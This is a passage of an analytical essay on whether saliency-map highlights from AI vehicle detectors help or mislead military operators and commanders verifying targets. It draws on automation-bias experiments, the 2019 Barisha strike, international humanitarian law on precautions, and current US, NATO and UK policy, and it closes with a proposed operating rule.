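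The benefit of pairing a person with an AI depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. When people beat the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI beat people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people named birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. The AI was also 73% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews, but people managed only 55%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, an operator who is good at recognising vehicles would gain from a detector, while a weaker one would have more reason to rely on its highlights but be less able to judge them.

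A newer analysis partly reverses the finding on explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But the review covers only generative AI, whose explanations are usually text, and excludes simple classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* also describes the result on explanations as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The result is therefore weak evidence for adding saliency maps to a targeting display.

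### Simulated strikes and aircraft

The experiments closest in subject to targeting did not use saliency maps. They tested what people do when a machine classifies someone as an enemy or not.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports on simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight greyscale images for about two thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned that it could be wrong, but participants were not told that its opinions were random.

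In the first experiment, with 135 people, initial answers were right 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, people changed their answer in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, they changed their answer in 67% of cases, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. People were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously.

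Participants' confidence also changed with the robot's answer. In the first experiment, their initial confidence averaged 55 out of 100. It rose by about 16 points when the robot's answer matched theirs and they kept it. Because the match was random, it had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have affected their confidence.

The participants may have reasoned sensibly, given what they believed. If someone who is right 72% of the time thinks the robot is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, they should expect the robot alone to be right in 0.28 × 0.80 = 0.224 of all cases and themselves alone in 0.72 × 0.20 = 0.144. Switching to the robot's answer when the two disagree is then sensible. In the second experiment, people rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to assume a competence that nobody had demonstrated, and an operator with a newly delivered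 detector could make the same mistake.

The task is a crude model of targeting. It tests memory for symbols, the participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues write that it bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Another study suggests that trust depends on what the machine is advising about. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. People may thus accept a machine's identification of an object but reject its advice on whether to attack. The label "military vehicle" can avoid that resistance because it sounds like a fact about the object.

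*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested a more realistic task, aircraft identification, with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If operators follow the same curve, a short introductory course could leave them trusting AI more than if they had taken no course.

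In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. On the easier rounds, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals apparently include trials in which the AI was right or agreed with the participant. The 702 members of the public did five easy rounds each, and an AI advised in about four rounds out of nine, so they received advice of any kind in roughly 1,560 trials, close to the paper's total of 1,592. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, their model predicted that 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of the cadets would follow it.

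The same counting problem affects the paper's other main result, that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Participants whose first answer was right and matched the AI's advice had nothing to change, but they seem to have been counted as rejecting the advice. The 45% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much either group distrusts machines.

The cadets' advantage could come from military training, but they also took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools had become common, and they were better at the task. They scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the public, which is close to chance with two possible answers. The gap between the groups in handling wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Because the cadets are future officers and the task was military, this is the best available result on soldiers and automation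 bias. However, the test included no highlights and no civilians in the images, and the cadets had nothing at stake beyond a little course credit.

### From the analyst's screen to the commander's

Each of these experiments tested one person with one source of advice. In targeting, an analyst often reports to a commander who has not watched the video. No published study appears to have examined how a highlight affects both the analyst's report and the commander's decision, so any account of this must be inferred from the experiments on individuals and from past strikes.

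The analyst's confidence probably grows first. An on-target highlight should raise the probability that the truck is military from 0.82 to 0.84, but an analyst who reacts as Holbrook's participants did will become much more confident than that. The analyst then chooses a frame to send, naturally one where the highlight looks sensible.

If an analyst picks the frame with the best highlight to show the commander, the picture can lose its value as evidence. Suppose the software mistakes a farm lorry for an army truck in ten frames, and each frame's saliency map has only a 30% chance of highlighting the lorry. If the frames were independent, the chance that at least one map highlights it would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The analyst could then find a good picture almost as easily for a farm lorry as for an army truck. Successive frames resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but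 the commander still cannot tell from one picture how many others the analyst passed over.

The commander also receives the picture without most of the information needed to judge it, such as how often similar highlights have accompanied wrong detections, which method drew the map and what the map for "civilian lorry" looked like. If the score is sent with the picture, the commander may read 0.91 as a 91% chance that the detection is correct. Even spoken doubts can fade over a few relays, as the "possible children" did in Uruzgan. A still image with a coloured patch won't include the word "possible" unless somebody adds a caption.

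The commander now has an analyst's judgment and a picture that seems to confirm it, but the analyst reached that judgment by looking at the picture. Suppose the analyst approves every flagged truck with an on-target highlight. The approval then adds no evidence, and the probability remains 0.84. A commander who treats the analyst as an independent observer with a likelihood ratio of 5, the figure for the visual observer in Ralston's made-up example, multiplies the odds from 5.3 to about 27 and gets a probability of 0.96. If the threshold for firing is 0.9, the commander will approve an attack that the evidence does not support. This can happen without either person being careless, since each relied on what the other appeared to know.

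A commander who receives the highlighted image, rather than only the words "military vehicle", may notice that the highlight lies on the road, or ask for the next frame. But the lawyer who saw no threat in Uruzgan had the video, and a sceptic would find much less evidence in a single selected frame.

The sender's description of the system may also matter. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, although the advice was equally reliable in both cases. A caption that gave the measured error rate might similarly make a commander less likely to rely on the system, while an image labeled only "AI-confirmed" would probably make a commander more likely to rely on it.

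### Barisha, 2019

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Project Maven's software reportedly detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

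*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports this story in The Intercept. The monitoring group Airwars published the same investigation as *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which cites Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* for Maven's part in the raid. The two articles are therefore one source on this point, and it depends on the book. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

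Neither article mentions a saliency map or describes what the commander saw on a screen or heard over the radio, so nobody can say whether automation bias played a part. The commander may have had other reasons to think the vehicle was a threat, such as its direction of travel during a raid. If Manson's account is right, the software worked as its makers intended by finding a vehicle that people had overlooked. But the detection showed only that something was there. Barakat and his friends were civilians by his account, and a box or a highlight on their vehicle would have looked the same if they had been fighters.

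## Whether reliance on a highlight meets the duty to verify

The commander at Barisha, like anyone who orders an attack, had to do everything feasible to verify that the target was a military objective. A detection can start that process, but scholars disagree about how much an explanation of the detection adds. Some think a commander can hardly verify a target without an explanation, while others think explanations may make operators more careless.

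### What explanations are for

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, takes the first view in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). Sullivan argues that to verify a target, a commander must understand both the information behind the recommendation and how the system weighed it. Sullivan adds that explanations matter throughout the law. Police officers have to give reasons for an arrest, and whether an attack was lawful often depends on whether the attacker's explanation is true.

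The argument is strongest for systems that draw on data the commander never sees. Press reports, whose accuracy is in dispute, describe an Israeli system called Lavender that rated residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Wolf (2025) recounts in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the clues reportedly included frequent changes of phone or address. A commander who receives only a name and a rating has no evidence to check.

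The truck is different because the commander can look at it. Commanders also rely on instruments they could not explain, such as software that recognises an aircraft by the flicker of its engine blades. They need to know how often such an instrument is wrong, and in what conditions, and a saliency map doesn't show this. It also supplies only part of what Sullivan asks for, because it marks where the detector's evidence was but not what it was.

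Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that armed forces overrate explanations. Explanations help engineers design a system and find its faults, Wood says, but soldiers mainly need to predict when it will work. Wood repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software drew two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The two looked almost the same. Explanations can therefore give an unjustified first impression that a system is reliable. Commanders may also come to treat an explanation as a formality, and neglect to train people who know the system's faults.

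Wood compares a good operator to the handler of a combat dog, who can't read the dog's mind but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. The trials with clinicians and mine hunters support Wood's doubts about explanations for users. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a handler usually finds out quickly whether the dog was right, while an operator watching trucks on a screen may never learn which ones carried flour. The operator could therefore learn from experience how the detector usually behaves, but not when it is wrong. Armies would have to provide that feedback by testing the detector, with its operators, on trucks whose identity they know.

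*Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) examines when opacity itself is unlawful. Kwik and Van Engers find no rule that bans opaque AI. But several rules assume that people can foresee what a weapon will do, and a fully opaque system could make those rules impossible to follow. The paper mainly covers robotic weapons and excludes digital systems that only support decisions, so its conclusions apply to the truck detector by analogy.

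Kwik and Van Engers expect a commander to have a reasonable understanding of how the system will behave in the situation at hand, but not to interpret its algorithm in the field. Engineers should interpret it during development and pass on the weaknesses they find, and legal reviewers can approve a weapon on conditions, such as a ban on using it where it has failed. On their view, a detector with no saliency map could be lawful if its operators knew how often it mistakes farm lorries for army trucks, while one with a convincing map might be unlawful if its error rates had never been measured. Kwik and Van Engers still want explanations, provided they are accurate as well as persuasive.

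### Precautions before an operator looks

The duty to verify exists to reduce the chance of attacking a civilian by mistake, so Wolf argues that it covers every stage at which somebody can raise or lower that chance. These stages are deciding which classes of object are lawful targets, choosing a method of recognising them, choosing the features to recognise them by, classifying each candidate, and finding the right one. For the truck, most of these stages were over before the operator's shift began. People had already decided to use a detector and trained it on pictures in which canvas covers tended to appear on army trucks.

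Legal commentary on the duty to verify mostly discusses whether an object qualifies as a target, not whether the attacker has recognised it correctly. Wolf argues that careful legal work achieves nothing if sloppy recognition then sends the missile to the wrong building, as happened at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. This is convincing, and it means that a commander can't satisfy the duty just by putting a human in front of a badly chosen detector.

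Wolf also separates the features that make something a lawful target from proxy features that tend to accompany them. An army truck is a military objective because the enemy's forces use it. A canvas cover is only a proxy, and its value as evidence depends on how many civilian trucks have one. Highlights will mostly fall on proxies, since a picture seldom shows who uses a truck. Wolf's first precaution is therefore to measure the rate of false positives, because without that rate nobody can judge whether the system distinguishes well enough or whether a further precaution is worth the burden.

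The operator can check a target proposed by the software in two ways. One is what Wolf calls a human plausibility test, which amounts to asking "Does this look right?" The other is to check a feature that the software has not used, such as a company name on a lorry's door. Looking at a highlight is a plausibility test. According to Wolf, the value of such a test depends on the operator's time, training and working hours, and on how understandable the system is. A saliency map helps at most with understanding the system. It may even weaken the test, because the highlighted part of a wrongly labelled lorry is often the part that looks most like an army truck.

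### The truck in three variants

Before attacking the truck, a commander must reasonably believe that it is a military objective and must have done what was feasible to verify this. A high probability that the truck is a military objective does not excuse skipping an easy check. The commander might still lack a reasonable belief after making every feasible check.

The table uses the same invented figures as before and adds a road where only 20 of every 1,000 trucks are military, perhaps because the road leads to a market.

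| What the commander has | Probability with 200 military trucks per 1,000 | Probability with 20 military trucks per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The detection only | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| The detection and an on-target highlight | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| The detection and a gun barrel that an analyst can see | Over 0.99 | 0.96 |
| The detection and an independent radar response | 0.97 | 0.75 |

A reasonable commander could not treat the truck as verified from only the detection and a highlight on the cargo bed while the drone still has three hours of fuel. Watching longer, zooming in and asking for a radar aircraft are all feasible, and any of them could reveal more than the highlight. This is so even if 0.84 passes Schmitt and Schauss's threshold, because their inequality covers how sure an attacker must be and leaves out how much effort the attacker must make to verify the target. On the market road, the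 truck is probably civilian despite the highlight, and no reasonable commander could believe otherwise. If nobody has measured the detector's errors on similar roads, the commander can't calculate a probability.

Time pressure limits how soldiers can verify a target, but it doesn't strengthen the case for relying on the highlight. If the truck is speeding toward a checkpoint, the soldiers there can't wait for a radar aircraft. They may still be able to shout, fire a flare or shoot in front of the truck, and whether the driver brakes is real evidence. If they end up firing at the truck, their justification is its behaviour and the danger to them, and the highlight adds almost nothing.

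In the second variant, the highlight leads an analyst to the anti-aircraft gun on the truck's bed. A reasonable commander could then treat the truck as verified on either road, unless something else suggested otherwise. The gun also bears much more directly than a canvas cover on whether the truck is a lawful target.

The main risk is that the highlight makes the analyst see a gun that isn't there, much as the drone crew at Uruzgan reported rifles that didn't exist. The figure of over 0.99 depends on analysts seeing a gun on only 1% of the civilian trucks that the detector flags. If a coloured patch leads them to see one on 10%, the likelihood ratio falls from 60 to 6 and the probability on the busier military road falls to 0.96. If they see one on 30%, the probability falls to 0.90. A second analyst could quickly check the enlarged picture without seeing the highlight or hearing what the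 first one saw. If the visible feature is weaker evidence than a gun, such as a spare wheel behind the cab, the commander is relying on a proxy again and needs to know how many civilian trucks have it.

On the first road, an independent radar response also justifies treating the truck as military, provided that the harm of a mistake is less than 36 times the advantage of a correct attack. Adding the on-target highlight raises the probability that the truck is military only from 0.97 to 0.98, so a commander who would attack with the radar and the highlight should nearly always be willing to attack with the radar alone. On the market road, a quarter of the trucks that trigger both sensors are civilian, so the commander should keep looking.

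Radar can't show who uses the truck, either. To rule out a civilian owner or a medical unit, the commander would need to look for markings or watch where the truck goes.

### Whether showing a highlight is a precaution

An army might argue that showing operators a highlight is one of the feasible precautions the law requires. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay or missed targets. In one of Wolf's examples, a change to the software halves the false positives. If two in ten proposed targets are wrong, the change prevents one mistake in every ten proposals, but if one in a hundred is wrong, it prevents one in every two hundred proposals. The truck detector's error rate, 40 false detections among 220, is close to two in ten, so an improvement might be feasible even if it caused considerable delay or missed targets.

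A highlight helps meet the duty to verify only if it reduces mistakes. Wolf measures a human check by the share of the software's false positives that the operator rejects. Suppose that operators without a map reject 12 of the 40 false detections, or 30%. With a map, they reject 6 of the 8 whose highlights fall outside the truck. The other 32 highlights look right, which reassures the operators, and they reject only 4 of those detections. In total, they reject 10 of the 40, or 25%, even though the map exposed some errors.

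If well-designed trials show no gain in accuracy, as happened with the mine hunters, the display has no known benefit to civilians and still takes time. The law would then not require it, and a commander could not count it as a precaution. An army might do better by showing a warning only when the highlight falls outside the truck. In the example, operators would still reject 6 of those 8 trucks, and if they kept rejecting 30% of the other 32, they would catch about 16 of the 40. But operators might come to treat the absence of a warning as reassurance, so the army would have to test the warning too.

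Saliency maps are more plausibly a precaution when engineers use them to test a detector before an army buys or deploys it. An army that found, as Li and colleagues did, that a network relied on the ground around the vehicles could choose a different network or forbid its use in unfamiliar terrain. Engineers also have more time than operators, and they can plant cues and check whether the maps find them. Wood sees the greatest value of explanations at this stage, as do Kwik and Van Engers. If Wolf is right that the duty to verify covers the choice of method and features, the law may require such testing wherever it is feasible.

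According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a party that chooses a faster, AI-enabled method cannot use the resulting time pressure to excuse missing precautions. On this reading, if an army's detector flags 80 trucks an hour and the army assigns one analyst to them, it could not justify relying on highlights by saying that the analyst has only 45 seconds per truck.

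That position partly conflicts with Wolf, who counts slower operations as a military disadvantage. One way to reconcile them is to give full weight to time pressure that the enemy creates, as when a truck races toward a checkpoint, and much less to pressure that the attacker could relieve by adding analysts. The treaty does not expressly make this distinction, but without it an army could avoid almost any precaution by speeding up its operations.

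### When a convincing highlight is wrong

Suppose the highlight falls on the truck's canvas cover, the commander attacks, and the truck turns out to be a farm lorry carrying hay. Kwik and Van Engers write that the law of armed conflict does not penalise attackers who act rationally and in good faith but fail because of an accident, bad luck or a reasonable mistake. The attackers must still have considered the information they should have. A commander who had three hours to look but fired because of the highlight did not make a reasonable mistake, even if the belief was sincere. A commander who zoomed in, got an independent radar response and was unlucky probably made a reasonable mistake, but that excuse doesn't depend on the highlight.

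Criminal liability is harder to establish than a breach of the rules on targeting. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact is a defence if it negates the intent or knowledge that the crime requires, and a careless but sincere belief that the lorry was military might do so. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians in the Galić case. A commander who trusted a false highlight could therefore be convicted in one court but not in another, and the state could be responsible for an unlawful attack either way.

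The answer also depends on who knew of the detector's flaw. Suppose tests had shown that the detector confuses canvas-backed lorries with army trucks and that its highlights look equally convincing on both. If the commander knew this and relied on the display anyway, mistaking a lorry for an army truck was foreseeable and the highlight does not excuse it. Relying on the display could also support a finding that the commander knowingly accepted the risk.

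If the test report never left headquarters, the commander's belief may have been reasonable, but headquarters failed to take a feasible precaution by not passing on the warning. Kwik and Van Engers describe a related failure with the Patriot batteries in 2003. The designers had paid too little attention to finding the system's weaknesses, so the operators did not know about faults they could have guarded against. An army can't use its operators' ignorance as an excuse when its own decisions caused that ignorance.

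If the developer hid the flaw from the army, the army has a better excuse, but only if it did its own testing. The developer's intent may be hard to prove. Kwik and Van Engers discuss an American case in which the trader Coscia used algorithms to manipulate a market. In finding that he had the necessary intent, the court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for programs that worked this way. A developer is unlikely to ask for software that misidentifies lorries. An investigator might more plausibly find a message asking engineers to adjust the display because customers prefer highlights that fall on the vehicle.

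A reasonable mistake may become unreasonable when it is repeated. States have a duty to prevent violations from recurring, so after an investigation finds that canvas covers fooled the detector, the army has to fix the software, restrict it or warn every unit that uses it. A commander who has received the warning can no longer claim that a highlight on canvas misled them.

Stored maps can help investigators, but they can also mislead them. Kwik and Van Engers worry that opacity protects users because they can say they could not have foreseen an error. That defence is weaker if the record shows that the highlight was on the road, not the lorry, and the commander fired without looking again. But a neat, unfaithful highlight would make an unreasonable decision look reasonable. Investigators therefore need both the detector and the image, so they can cover the lorry and see whether the detector's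 score falls.

### What current policies require

NATO and the United States now put less emphasis on explaining individual AI outputs. NATO's first AI strategy, in 2021, included a principle of "Explainability and Traceability". The alliance recommitted to its principles in 2024 but, as Sullivan points out, set no goals for making AI explainable. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States and other countries adopted in 2023, doesn't mention explainability. Its signatories promise transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Sullivan objects that these commitments cover what goes into a model but not the model itself.

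The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including remotely operated armed platforms. Wood notes that the department treats explainability as a relevant factor in developing and using such systems. A detector on an armed drone probably falls under the directive, but it is less clear that one feeding an intelligence analyst's screen does. The boundary is contested because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

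*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but none of its definitions of these terms requires anyone to understand why a system produced a particular output. Controllability comes closest, since it means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary.

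For saliency maps, the omission may matter less than it seems. An army could satisfy a vague demand for explanations by adding a coloured patch to the screen. The White House defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", which at least lets someone ask which roads the engineers tested. The value of that standard depends on the quality of the testing. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if its update shortened testing or restricted human judgement over the use of force. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the panel's approval, which is a first step in Congress but does not make the rules law.

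Since 2022, British policy has listed "understanding" among its ethical principles for military AI, meaning that the relevant people must appropriately understand a system and its outputs. Human Rights Watch reports that in 2025 British forces tried out a prototype digital targeting system, Project ASGARD, which is supposed to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. The shorter that cycle, the more of the understanding has to come from training and testing beforehand.

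The United Nations held informal, non-binding exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, following a General Assembly resolution. In its briefing for them, Human Rights Watch called on states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they had put several safeguards in place, including predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability in all systems. The briefing also describes kinds of opacity that a saliency map can't remove, such as missing information about the data, faults in how sensors and software interact, official secrecy, and too little time or training.

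### What a usable rule could contain

None of these policies tells an operator what to do with a highlight. A rule that did could be short:

1. Treat a highlight as a lead. Do not cite it as confirmation of the detection that produced it.
2. Before an attack, confirm the target with an independent source or with a feature that a second person can see without the highlight.
3. If the highlight falls off the target, stop and look again.
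4. Record what the operator saw and what check followed.

The second requirement matters most, and it is the easiest to evade. A database entry and a software recommendation based on it are one source, as the accounts of the Minab strike suggest. The rule would also need an exception for soldiers who face an immediate threat and have no time for a second source. Commanders should record each use of the exception and the reason for it. If a unit uses it for most of its attacks, the unit probably has too few analysts, or the exception is too broad.

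The third requirement might let some military trucks with off-target highlights escape while the operators look again, but it would give the operators a chance to catch 8 of the 40 mistakes in the running example. The army should drop this requirement for any mapping method that fails basic tests of faithfulness.

A useful record would include the video frames, the box and its score, the map, the method and settings that produced it, and any maps for other labels that the operator saw. It should also include the frames that the analyst passed over, since one good picture out of ten can make a weak case look strong. If possible, someone should later add what the truck turned out to be. These records would help the army estimate the error rates that Wolf wants and give operators the feedback that Wood's dog handler gets. They would be a biased sample, however, because the army is more likely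 to learn the truth about trucks it attacks than about those it lets go.

Units could still turn the rule into the box-ticking that Wood fears. One safeguard would be to make the person requesting an attack state the grounds without mentioning the software. They would have to say "The truck has an anti-aircraft gun on its bed" rather than "The system highlighted the cargo bed," and the commander could then ask to see the gun.
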